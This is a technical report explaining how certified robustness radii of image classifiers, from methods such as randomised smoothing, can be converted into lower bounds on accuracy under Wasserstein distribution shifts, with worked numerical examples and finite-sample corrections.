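# Turning certified robustness radii into accuracy guarantees under distribution shift

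## Certified radii and shifts of the data distribution

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers measure its accuracy on test data, and the result holds only for data of the same kind. An attacker can change the classifier's answer by altering a single input, often too slightly for a person to notice. The whole stream of inputs can also change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a road camera goes from summer into winter. After such a change, called a distribution shift, the inputs no longer come from the same probability distribution as the test data.

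Research on certified robustness developed mainly to defend against adversarial attacks. For each input, it provides a certified radius, a size below which no change to the input is proven to make the model's answer wrong. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) sought a lower bound on a model's accuracy that holds for every data distribution within a given distance of the original. Certified radii can also provide such a bound if they are known for many inputs. The distance between inputs must be kept separate from the distance between distributions, because a radius that is safe for changes to an input is not necessarily a safe distance for the distribution to shift.

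### Distance to failure and the certified radius

A toy classifier labels photographs using only their average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10. It answers "night" below 6 and "day" at 6 or above. If a photograph's true label is "night", the classifier is wrong at every brightness of 6 or more, so those brightnesses form the failure set of "night". In general, the failure set of a label contains all inputs on which the classifier gives a different answer.

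The distance to failure of an input x, written d(x), is the smallest distance from x to the failure set of its label. A night photograph of brightness 2 has d = 4. A night photograph of a floodlit stadium, with brightness 7, is already in the failure set, so d = 0. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) call this quantity the "distance to misclassification" in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

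We can't read d(x) off a number line for a real network, because its inputs have too many dimensions. Even the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, have 3,072 colour values each, and the failure set is an intricate region in a space of that many dimensions. If an attack finds a wrong answer at some distance from x, then d(x) is at most that distance. The certified radius r(x) is a proven lower bound on d(x), so every input closer to x than r(x) gets the right answer. Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that this guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Many certificates prove only that the answer stays the same within the radius, which doesn't help if the answer at x is wrong. So by convention, r(x) = 0 if the classifier gets x wrong or if no proof succeeds.

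Certified radii come from three families of methods. Randomised smoothing builds a classifier that returns the class the network predicts most often under random noise, and derives the radius from how much more often the network predicts that class than any other. Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer and checks whether the output range allows a wrong answer. Complete verifiers search until they find either a proof of robustness or a counterexample, given enough time.

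Suppose that one of these methods has run on five night photographs:

| Brightness | Distance to failure d | Certified radius r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The certified accuracy curve A(t) is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least t. In the toy example, A(0), the ordinary accuracy, is 80%, A(1) is 60%, and A(2) is 40%. The curve never rises as t grows, and it can understate robustness. Four of the five photographs have a distance to failure of at least 1, but the method proved this for only three. Publications often report only a point or two from the curve. For instance, Levine and Feizi's "median certified accuracy" is the largest radius at which the curve is at least 50%, which is 1.5 here. Under a distribution shift, the rest of the curve matters too.

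### Distance between distributions

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) distinguishes a certified radius, which concerns the neighbourhood of one point, from distributional robustness, which concerns a model's average performance over a new distribution. Connecting the two requires a measure of how far the distribution has moved, which here is the Wasserstein distance.

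A distribution can be treated as a total mass of 100% spread over the possible inputs. Suppose 50% of night photographs have brightness 0, 30% have brightness 1 and 20% have brightness 3, and after a change of camera the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. One plan for turning the old distribution into the new one moves 30% of the mass from 0 to 1 and 10% from 1 to 3. Multiplying each mass by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. A less direct plan moves 30% from 0 to 3 and then 20% back from 3 to 1, for a total of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any plan can achieve.

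For points on a line, the smallest average distance that any plan can achieve equals the area between the two cumulative distributions, a formula that Levine and Feizi quote. Between 0 and 1, the cumulative shares are 50% and 20%, a gap of 0.3 over a length of 1. Between 1 and 3, they are 80% and 70%, a gap of 0.1 over a length of 2. The area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, which is 0.5 again, so no plan has a smaller average distance.

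Formally, a plan π is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z follows the original distribution P and z′ follows the new distribution Q. With a cost c(z, z′) for each move, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is

W(P, Q) = inf over all plans π of E[c(z, z′)],

the least average cost that any plan can achieve or approach. The shift budget ε of a guarantee is the largest Wasserstein distance from the original distribution that the guarantee covers.

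Kumar and colleagues give a good reason for choosing the Wasserstein distance over other measures of difference between distributions. If a new camera darkens every photograph slightly, the old and new distributions may have no images in common. Total variation, which compares how much probability two distributions put on the same events, then takes its maximum value of one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite, but the Wasserstein distance stays small.

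The data are labelled inputs, so the cost c has to account for both the input and the label. This report follows Kumar and colleagues throughout in setting c to the distance between the two inputs if the label stays the same, and to infinity if it changes. A plan with finite cost therefore moves inputs without changing their labels. This definition suits shifts caused by dimmer lighting, sensor noise or deliberate tampering.

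The guarantee does not cover changes in the labels, including changes in the mix of classes. If half of the test photographs are night scenes and the camera in use records 51%, some mass would have to move from "day" to "night", which has infinite transport cost. The Wasserstein distance is then infinite, so no shift budget covers even this small change. A user who expects the mix of classes to change has to treat that separately, for instance by working out a guarantee for each class. Each input also keeps its label however far it is shifted, so a night photograph brightened to 9 still counts as "night", even if any person would now call it day. This hardly matters for small shifts, but for large ones the guarantee may concern a distribution whose labels nobody would accept.

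### Fixed and average budgets

Certified accuracy at radius t covers shifts that move each input by at most t. A Wasserstein guarantee allows individual inputs to move any distance, as long as the average distance over the whole distribution is at most ε. Kumar and colleagues argue that real shifts are more like the second kind, since the effect of weather or lighting on an image varies with time and place.

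A fixed budget for each input corresponds to the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, which measures a transport plan by its longest move instead of its average move. A proposition in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states that the worst expected loss over all distributions within order-infinity distance t equals the average, over the original data, of the worst loss within distance t of each input. Certified accuracy at radius t is therefore already a guarantee for all of these shifted distributions, though they form a much smaller family than the order-1 distance allows.

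The difference matters because an adversary with an average budget can leave robust inputs alone and use the whole budget on fragile ones. The five photographs from the earlier example have true distances to failure of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a fixed budget of 1 for each photograph, the adversary can cause only the one at distance 1 to newly fail, and accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. With an average budget of 1, the adversary has five units of movement to divide among the photographs. It uses one unit on the photograph at distance 1 and two on the photograph at distance 2, and both fail. The remaining two units are half of what the photograph at distance 4 needs, so half of its mass fails (in a distribution, each photograph stands for many like it). The photographs at distances 5 and 0 don't move, and accuracy ends at 30%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for a finite set of points, this greedy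 order, which starts with the points closest to failure, is the worst an adversary can do.

A more extreme example shows why accuracy certified at radius ε may not hold under a Wasserstein shift of ε. Suppose every photograph has brightness 4 and a distance to failure of 2, and the certificates prove the full distance. Certified accuracy at radius 1.9 is then 100%. But if a shift moves 95% of the photographs from 4 to 6 and leaves the others in place, the average distance moved is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. This is a Wasserstein shift of 1.9, and it reduces accuracy to 5%. If the distances to failure were only just above 1.9, a shift of the same size could reduce accuracy almost to zero. The implication does hold in the other direction. If no input moves further than ε, the average distance moved cannot exceed ε either, so a lower bound on accuracy under a Wasserstein shift of ε also applies when each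 input can move by at most ε.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove an inequality that shows how much extra robustness a guarantee under distribution shift requires. For any radius R, a transport plan that moves the probability mass an average distance of ε can move at most a share ε/R of it further than R, since otherwise those moves alone would push the average above ε. The error after the shift is therefore at most ε/R plus the share of original inputs on which a perturbation of size at most R can cause an error. At R = ε the first term is already 100%, so the bound is useful only for radii well above ε.

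How far above depends on the problem. In a numerical example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disc of radius 1, took the smallest convex region around them, and counted any new point outside the region as an error. For a shift budget of 0.001, the best of the 30 radii they tried was 23 times the budget. It gave an error bound of about 21%, while a shift they constructed by hand within the same budget produced an error of about 12%. With 2,000 points and a budget of 0.0001, the best radius was 61 times the budget. The guarantee for a shift of ε thus depends on how many inputs withstand perturbations many times larger than ε, so the conversion from radii to accuracy uses the whole curve A(t).

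Experiments on real networks are consistent with this, though they use attacks rather than certificates. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked top CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The budget for the largest change in any colour value was 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The networks kept an average accuracy of 57.66% under a fixed budget, but 45.46% under an average budget of the same size. With a standard objective, the average-budget attack left accuracy at 79%. The drop appeared only when Bai and colleagues changed the objective so that the attack ignored images the network already misclassified.

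They used an order-2 average, the square root of the mean squared distance, which penalises long moves more heavily than order 1 does. Every shift within an order-2 budget also lies within an order-1 budget of the same size, so the worst case for order 1 is at least as bad. Since an attack may not find the worst shift, the true worst case may be worse than 45.46% even at order 2.

The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy under a fixed budget can serve as a rough proxy for accuracy under an average budget. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, compared five networks under both budgets at 8/255. Each network's accuracy was between 14 and 18.5 percentage points lower under the average budget, but their ranking stayed the same. After a little further training against the average-budget attack, all five improved under the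 average budget, but three got worse under the fixed one. One of those three gained 4.86 points under the average budget and lost 2.21 under the fixed budget.

### Wasserstein distance within a single image

The phrase "Wasserstein robustness" has a second meaning in this literature. Levine and Feizi certify classifiers against attacks whose size is measured by the Wasserstein distance between two individual images. They scale the pixel intensities of each image to add up to one, so that the image becomes a distribution of brightness over pixel positions. Moving a tenth of the total brightness three pixels to the left then produces an image at distance 0.3 from the original. The idea behind the attack is that a person is less likely to notice brightness that has moved a short way than the same amount of brightness that has moved far.

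Levine and Feizi certify a radius r(x) for each image x, measured in a Wasserstein distance that treats light as mass moving between the image's pixels. Like any other certified radius, r(x) is a fixed budget for one image. A distribution shift instead moves probability between whole images. If their image distance were used as the cost c between inputs, a list of their radii would yield a guarantee for distribution shifts, with one Wasserstein distance nested inside another. The shift budget would then limit how far brightness moves within an image, averaged over all images.

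## From a list of radii to a bound on accuracy

The conversion bound is a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under every distribution within the shift budget ε. It depends only on ε and how the certified radii are distributed over the inputs. The theorem behind it comes from operations research. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, asked how inaccurate a calculated risk can be if the probability model is slightly wrong. One of their applications is the chance that an insurer runs out of reserves. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) released a very similar result a few days later, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Both papers work with a general set of bad outcomes, which for a classifier is the failure set.

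### A price on movement

Suppose an adversary moves probability mass around. It gains 1 for each unit of mass that ends up misclassified and loses λ for each unit of distance that a unit of mass moves. If the classifier gets an input x right, the adversary has two sensible choices. It can leave x in place, for a net gain of 0, or move it to the nearest point of the failure set, for a net gain of 1 − λd(x). The better choice gives max(0, 1 − λd(x)). The same formula holds if x is already misclassified, since d(x) = 0 and the adversary gains 1 without moving anything.

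This profit leads to a bound on the error. Let z be a labelled input from the original distribution and z′ the labelled input to which a transport plan moves it. For every λ ≥ 0,

1[z′ is misclassified] ≤ λc(z, z′) + max(0, 1 − λd(z)).

If the classifier gets z′ right, the left side is 0 and the inequality holds because no term on the right is negative. If it gets z′ wrong, the left side is 1. If z′ also has the same label as z, the two inputs are at least d(z) apart by the definition of d, so the right side is at least λd(z) + 1 − λd(z) = 1. Moves that change the label have infinite cost, so a plan with a finite average cost never includes them.

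Now average both sides over the whole plan. The left side becomes the error rate after the shift. On the right, the average cost is at most ε if the plan is the cheapest one. (If no plan attains the least cost, plans that come arbitrarily close to it give the same result.) Therefore

error after the shift ≤ λε + E[max(0, 1 − λd(X))].

The expectation is over the original distribution alone. The shifted distribution no longer appears on the right, which is why a single calculation covers every shift within the budget. Since the inequality holds for each λ, the best bound comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, proved that nothing is lost in doing so:

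worst-case error = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[max(0, 1 − λd(X))] }.

Nobody knows d(X) for a real network, but replacing it with the certified radius r(X) keeps the bound valid. Because r(x) ≤ d(x), the term max(0, 1 − λr(x)) is never smaller than max(0, 1 − λd(x)), so the replacement can only raise the error bound. The conversion bound is then

accuracy after the shift ≥ 1 − min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[max(0, 1 − λr(X))] }.

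An input with r = 0 counts as an error even before any shift. For a Wasserstein distance of order p, the formula is the same, with r^p and ε^p in place of r and ε.

### Spending the budget on the smallest radii

For a finite list of inputs there is no need to search for λ. The five photographs in the earlier example already showed the alternative, which is to spend the budget on the most fragile inputs first. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, give the procedure in a convenient form and credit it to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt. With n inputs of equal weight, it runs as follows:

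1. Sort the radii from smallest to largest.
2. Set aside a total budget of nε, since ε is an average over n inputs.
3. Go up the list and pay for each radius in full, for as long as the budget lasts.
4. When the remaining budget no longer covers the next radius, divide what is left by that radius. The result is the fraction of that input that fails.
5. Add up the failed inputs, including the fraction, and divide by n.

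Suppose ten inputs have certified radii 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00, and the shift budget is 0.05. These radii are invented, and the results calculated from them below are not published results. The total budget is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

| Certified radius | Budget spent so far | Part of the input that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | all |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | all |
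| 0.15 | 0.30 | all |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | two thirds |
| 0.40 to 1.00 (five inputs) | 0.50 | none |

In total, 4⅔ of the ten inputs fail, so the error is at most 46.7% and the certified accuracy under the shift is 53.3%, down from 90% without the shift.

The formula with λ gives the same number. The budget ran out at the input with radius r = 0.30, so λ should be 1/0.30, the value at which 1 − λr is zero for that input. The first term is λε = 0.05/0.30 = 0.167. In the second term, the four smallest radii contribute 1, 0.833, 0.667 and 0.5, and the other six contribute nothing, so the average over ten inputs is 3/10 = 0.30. The two terms sum to 0.467.

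The agreement between the greedy procedure and the formula with λ also proves the theorem for finite lists. If the radii are the true distances to failure, the greedy procedure gives an actual shift within the budget that causes 46.7% error, so the worst-case error is at least 46.7%. The formula with λ shows that no shift within the budget can cause more. The two results agree for any list if λ is set to one over the radius at which the budget runs out.

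Certified accuracy depends heavily on how the radii are spread. An even list with the same accuracy (90%) and average radius (0.40) as this uneven one has one input with radius 0 and nine with radius 4/9. With the even list, a total budget of 0.50 is enough to make only 1.125 more inputs fail. Including the input that had already failed, 2.125 of the ten inputs fail, so the certified accuracy is 78.75%.

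| Shift budget ε | Certified accuracy, uneven list | Certified accuracy, even list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 88.9% |
| 0.05 | 53.3% | 78.75% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 21.7% | 45% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

Both guarantees reach zero at ε = 0.40, because a shift equal to the average radius is enough to move every input as far as its certified radius. The uneven list loses most of its guaranteed accuracy early. A shift of only 0.005 removes the first ten points, while removing the last ten takes a further 0.10. The even list loses accuracy at a constant rate, and no other list with the same accuracy and average radius gives a higher guarantee at any ε. The average radius alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness under distribution shift, since a large group of inputs with tiny radii can make the bound very weak even when the average is respectable.

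### Reading the bound off a certified accuracy curve

Publications rarely print the individual radii. They more often print the certified accuracy curve A(t), and the conversion bound needs only this curve.

To see this, write T = 1/λ. The term max(0, 1 − r/T) is the same as 1 − min(r, T)/T. The average of min(r, T) over all inputs equals the area under the certified accuracy curve from 0 to T, since an input with radius r contributes to the height of the curve exactly up to t = r. Substituting this into the conversion bound gives

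accuracy after the shift ≥ max over T > 0 of (1/T)(∫₀ᵀ A(t)dt − ε).

For the uneven list, the curve has height 0.9 up to t = 0.05, then 0.8 up to 0.10, 0.7 up to 0.15 and 0.6 up to 0.30. The area up to T = 0.30 is 0.045 + 0.04 + 0.035 + 0.09 = 0.21. Subtracting the budget of 0.05 and dividing by 0.30 gives 53.3% again. Every choice of T gives a valid bound, so a bad choice only weakens the guarantee.

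One can also find the bound graphically, by lowering a horizontal line across the plot of A(t) until the area below the curve and above the line equals ε. The height of the line is then the certified accuracy. If ε is larger than the total area under the curve, which is the average radius, the certified accuracy is zero.

Blanchet and Murthy show that if the distances to failure are spread out smoothly, the worst-case error equals the share of the original distribution that lies within a distance 1/λ of the failure set, for the best λ. Accuracy under an average budget of ε therefore equals accuracy under a fixed budget of T = 1/λ, which is larger than ε. In the ten-input example, T is 0.30, six times the shift budget. Because the list is finite, the curve drops abruptly from 60% to 50% at T, and the bound of 53.3% lies between those values.

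### Why a smooth curve through published points is not safe

A published table may give certified accuracy at only four or five radii. The conversion bound then needs a curve that is guaranteed to lie on or below the true one. Since A(t) never rises, its value between two reported radii is at least the value reported at the larger one. We can therefore use a step function that equals this lower bound between reported radii and zero beyond the last one. The area under it can't exceed the area under the true curve, so the resulting bound is valid.

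A straight line or a smooth curve through the points can overestimate the area, because the true curve may drop immediately after a reported radius and stay low until the next one. For example, if a publication reported the uneven list's curve only at radii 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, the values would be 90%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Joining these points with straight lines gives a certified accuracy of 55.5% at ε = 0.05, but the full list gives only 53.3%. If the list's radii are the true distances, some shift within the budget lowers accuracy to 53.3%, so the interpolated guarantee would be false.

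The staircase gives a valid but much weaker bound of 40%. Most of that loss comes from the coarse spacing, since a budget of 0.05 is small compared with steps of 0.25. If the paper reported the curve at every multiple of 0.05, the staircase would match the true curve and give the full 53.3%. In general, for equally spaced points, the area the staircase misses is at most the spacing times the total drop of the curve up to T. To let readers compute the bound, a paper should therefore report the curve at fine spacing near zero, where fragile inputs use up the budget.

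### Cruder bounds

A shortcut needs only one point on the curve. It is the inequality of Campi and colleagues from the previous section, with certified radii in place of the perturbation test. For any threshold t,

error ≤ P(r < t) + ε/t.

Here P(r < t) is the share of inputs with a radius below t. For the uneven list at t = 0.30, the inequality gives 40% + 16.7% = 56.7%, and no other threshold gives a tighter bound. The exact conversion gives 46.7%. The threshold bound is ten points higher because it counts the four weakest inputs as errors without deducting them from the adversary's budget, then applies the whole budget to the remaining inputs. In the greedy procedure, those four inputs use 0.30 of the total budget of 0.50.

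The staircase reduces to the threshold bound when only one point on the curve is known. Setting T = t in the curve formula gives an accuracy of at least A(t) − ε/t. If a paper reports only a median certified radius M, the curve is at least 50% at M, so the accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 50% − ε/M. Knowing more points on the curve can only improve this guarantee.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses a different method, designed for any kind of loss, not just right and wrong answers. For classification, it assigns an infinite cost to changing a label, as the definition used here does. For each distance t, Chu takes the largest increase in loss possible for any sample within that distance, and then finds the smallest concave function that lies above these values. Its value at ε is an upper bound on how much a shift can increase the average loss.

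If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the largest rise jumps from 0 to 1 at the smallest positive distance to failure. Chu's limit on the added error is then ε divided by that distance, or 100% if the ratio exceeds 1. For the even list, this gives a total error of 10% + 0.05/0.444 = 21.25%, which is exact. For the uneven list, the one input with radius 0.05 raises the limit on the added error to 100%, so the bound is uninformative. Chu also gives a lower limit on the worst case, which corresponds to an adversary who gives each input the same share of the budget. For the uneven list, this is an error of 34.1% if the radii are the true distances, well below the 46.7% that the greedy adversary achieves. These bounds are useful for losses whose exact worst case is too hard to compute. For a classifier with a full list of radii, sorting the list is simpler and gives a tighter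 answer.

### Starting from a required accuracy

Sometimes the question runs the other way: a user can tolerate a certain error rate and wants to know how large a shift the classifier withstands. Chen and colleagues answer it for what operations researchers call a chance constraint, a requirement that a system stay safe with at least a given probability. Let e be the tolerated error rate, strictly between 0 and 1, and let d₍₁₎ ≤ d₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ d₍ₙ₎ be the sorted distances to failure. For a positive shift budget ε, the worst-case error is at most e if and only if

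(1/n)(d₍₁₎ + d₍₂₎ + … + d₍ₑₙ₎) ≥ ε.

If en is not a whole number, the sum includes only the corresponding fraction of its last term. The left side is the smallest shift that can make a share e of the inputs fail. If the budget is no larger than this, no shift within it can raise the error above e.

If we replace the distances with certified radii, the condition is still sufficient but may no longer be necessary. Suppose a user needs 70% accuracy. In the uneven list, the three smallest radii add up to 0.15, so the guarantee covers shifts up to 0.015. In the even list, they add up to 0.889, so the guarantee covers shifts up to 0.089, almost six times as far.

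Chen and colleagues point out that the condition does not work at ε = 0. The sum is then never negative, so the inequality always holds, even if the classifier already exceeds the user's error limit. A program that tests the condition at ε = 0 would approve a classifier with 10% error when the limit is 5%, so it should test plain accuracy instead.

They also rewrite the condition in a form that suits optimisation software. It holds if there are a number t ≥ 0 and a slack sᵢ ≥ 0 for each input such that

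dᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ for every i, and ε + (1/n)(s₁ + … + sₙ) ≤ et.

The slack measures how far an input falls short of the threshold t. Dividing the last inequality by t gives the price formula with λ = 1/t. This version is linear in the distances, so a designer can treat them as variables and look for a system whose distances are large enough, instead of only checking a finished one.

*Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) puts certified radii into this formula for power grids rather than classifiers. A grid operator schedules generation using forecasts of demand and renewable power, which are always somewhat wrong. Each past forecast error is a data point. The failure set contains the forecast errors under which the grid loses its intended operating state, violates a voltage or line-flow limit, or becomes unstable after small disturbances. Like a neural network's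 failure set, this set has no simple description. Finding the nearest failure exactly would require a difficult search for every data point, and the set's boundary moves whenever the operator changes the schedule.

Zhang and Chen instead prove that a ball of radius rᵢ around each data point contains no failure. They replace dᵢ with rᵢ in the condition of Chen and colleagues and optimise the schedule and the radii together. Their account of why the result is conservative also applies to classifiers. The formula adds no conservatism once the distances are known. Two sources of conservatism are the gap between each radius and the distance it bounds, and their stability test, which may reject stable states. Kumar and colleagues, who do work with classifiers, certify a randomised predictor without computing a list of radii.

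### When the bound is exact

The formula is exact under mild conditions when it uses the true distances to failure. Blanchet and Murthy assume that the failure set includes its boundary, that the transport cost satisfies a weak form of continuity, and that the cost is zero only for mass that does not move. Gao and Kleywegt prove the equality for every Wasserstein distance of finite order p ≥ 1. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends it to arbitrary transport costs, any measurable loss and any original distribution, under certain measurability conditions.

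The condition about the boundary doesn't matter, even for a classifier that gives the right answer in a tie. Gao and Kleywegt show that in Euclidean space, the worst case is the same with or without the boundary. An adversary only has to move mass an arbitrarily small extra distance to get it past the boundary.

With certified radii, the bound's exactness depends only on the inputs with radii below T. An input with a radius of at least T contributes nothing to the formula, so its certified radius can be far too low without affecting the bound, as long as it doesn't drop below T. In the uneven list, cutting the largest radius from 1.00 to 0.35 would leave the bound at 53.3%, but raising the 0.05 to 0.15 with a better certificate would increase it to 56.7%. The largest gains come from inputs that the classifier gets right but for which the proof failed. If the input with radius 0 were one of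 these, and a stronger method certified it at 0.50, the bound would rise to 63.3%. Work on certification therefore improves the bound most when it raises the smallest radii, although publications tend to highlight the largest ones.

The bound can also be loose because the certificate covers many points near an image that are not valid images, such as those with a negative colour value. If the nearest failure is such a point, the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest failure that a camera could record. The bound is still valid but too pessimistic for real images.

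The bound describes accuracy under the worst shift in the family. Accuracy falls that low only if the shift moves the most fragile inputs straight towards their nearest failures and leaves all the others unchanged. Fog or a new lens is unlikely to do this, so the accuracy observed after a real shift of size ε may be far above the guarantee even when the bound is exact.

### From test inputs to the true distribution

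So far the list of radii has stood for the whole original distribution, but in practice it comes from a test set, which is a random sample from that distribution. Applying the formula directly to the sample gives a guarantee for all distributions within ε of the sample, whereas a user wants a guarantee for distributions within ε of the true distribution.

One approach is to keep the sample at the centre and enlarge the budget until it also covers the distance between the sample and the true distribution. This is impractical in high dimensions. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, restates the standard result that, for large samples of size n in m dimensions, with m at least 2, the extra budget shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m). CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so halving the extra budget at that rate would take 2^3072 times as many images. Guo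 notes that the rate can be pessimistic in high dimensions, but even a far better one would leave the extra budget much larger than typical certified radii.

This approach fails when changing a label has infinite cost. A random test set almost never has exactly the same mix of classes as the true distribution, so the distance between the two is almost always infinite and no finite increase in the budget is enough.

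We can avoid this problem by keeping the true distribution at the centre from the start. The derivation of the bound works for any original distribution P, not just a finite list, and it uses P only through the average of max(0, 1 − λr(X)). The certified radius r(X) is a single number for each input, however many pixels the image has, so the test set only has to approximate the distribution of that number. Approximating P as a distribution over images would take an astronomical number of them.

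Statisticians have a precise tool for this. Suppose the n test inputs are independent draws from P and played no part in training or tuning the classifier. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the curve A(t) measured on the test set exceeds the true curve by at most

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

at every t simultaneously. Lowering the whole measured curve by this amount lowers the area up to T by the same amount times T. After division by T, the certified accuracy falls by exactly this amount. The correction is the same for every T and hence for every shift budget, so a user can compute the bound for many values of ε without paying for each one.

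At 99.9% confidence, the correction subtracts 1.9 percentage points from the bound for 10,000 test inputs and 8.3 points for 500. Halving the correction requires four times as many inputs, whatever the dimension. For the ten-input list, the correction would be 59 points, more than the bound of 53.3%, so the list works as an illustration but couldn't certify anything about a real classifier. If 10,000 test inputs had radii in the same proportions, the certified accuracy would be 51.5%.

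Some methods produce radii that are only probably correct. Randomised smoothing, for example, estimates class frequencies from random noise samples, so each radius may be too large with a probability of up to α. We can correct for this by counting every input whose radius is too large as misclassified. On average, such inputs make up at most a share α of the original distribution, so it is enough to add α to the error. With α = 0.001, the accuracy bound falls from 51.5% to 51.4%. The 10,000 radii don't all have to be correct at the same time, because the added α already covers an average of up to ten wrong ones.

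The guarantee covers shifts away from the true distribution, which nobody observes directly, so it can be hard to check whether a particular shift is covered. If a hospital buys a new scanner and wants to know whether the new images lie within ε of the old ones, it has only samples of both. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance from those samples converge slowly, a problem the conversion bound avoids. The accuracy guarantee needs only a few thousand test inputs, but checking from images alone that a shift is within ε may take far more.

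## Radii from randomised smoothing

The conversion bound accepts any valid list of radii. For large image classifiers, these usually come from randomised smoothing, because it needs only the network's predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius formula that most later work uses. At the time, smoothing was the only certification method shown to work on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

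### The majority-vote classifier

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary network, the base classifier, into a majority-vote classifier. For an image x, the majority-vote classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value. A program can only estimate the class probabilities, so it runs the base classifier on many copies of x, each with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer.

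If the most likely class has probability p > 1/2, the majority vote stays the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all colour values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.06 for p = 60%, 0.32 for p = 90% and 0.58 for p = 99%.

In the proof, we look for the worst base classifier that fits what we know. When the image moves from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the top class may lose probability. We know only that the base classifier returns this class on a region containing a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, that region contains as little as possible of the shifted cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, we can build this region by adding the points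 with the smallest ratio of shifted to original density until it contains a share p of the original cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

To hold a share p of the original cloud, the region must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ, so the top class keeps a probability of at least

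Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

No larger radius follows from p alone, since the base classifier with the flat boundary fits the known probability and fails just beyond the radius. A particular network can be far more robust than its certified radius shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose majority vote is the same everywhere, yet whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. They also attacked an ImageNet classifier and found a wrong answer within twice the certified radius for 53% of the images with a certificate. No proof could more than double the radius for those images. For the other 47%, it is unknown how much larger the radius could be.

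### From noisy copies to a radius

Since p is unknown, the procedure replaces it with a lower confidence bound. With the usual settings, it runs as follows for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the candidate's probability, an exact confidence limit for a proportion, which is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
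4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second set of draws has to be fresh because a class picked for its high count in one sample tends to have an inflated share in that sample. If the candidate class comes up in 99,000 of 100,000 draws, the lower bound on its probability is about 98.9%, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.57.

In the conversion, an abstention counts as a radius of zero, just as a wrong answer does. There is also a largest possible radius. If all n draws agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 draws, so no radius can exceed 3.81σ. That holds even for a base classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Raising the cap to 4σ would take about 218,000 draws. (The cap also reveals a slip in the summary table of Cohen and colleagues, which credits σ = 0.50 with 19% certified accuracy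 at radius 2.0. With that noise no radius can exceed 1.91, and their full table gives the 19% to σ = 1.00.)

The cap rarely affects the conversion bound, because the formula counts a radius only up to the threshold T. With σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95, while the best T in the CIFAR-10 example below is 0.50 at a shift budget of 0.05. The cap lowers the bound only when the budget is so large that the best T reaches the cap.

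Radii of zero, by contrast, lower the bound at every budget. If the majority vote is wrong, no proof can make the radius positive. Abstentions are more promising, but extra draws would increase their radii very little. With 100,000 draws, sampling error causes an abstention only if the true p is within about half a percentage point of 1/2, and with σ = 0.25 such an image has a radius of at most about 0.003.

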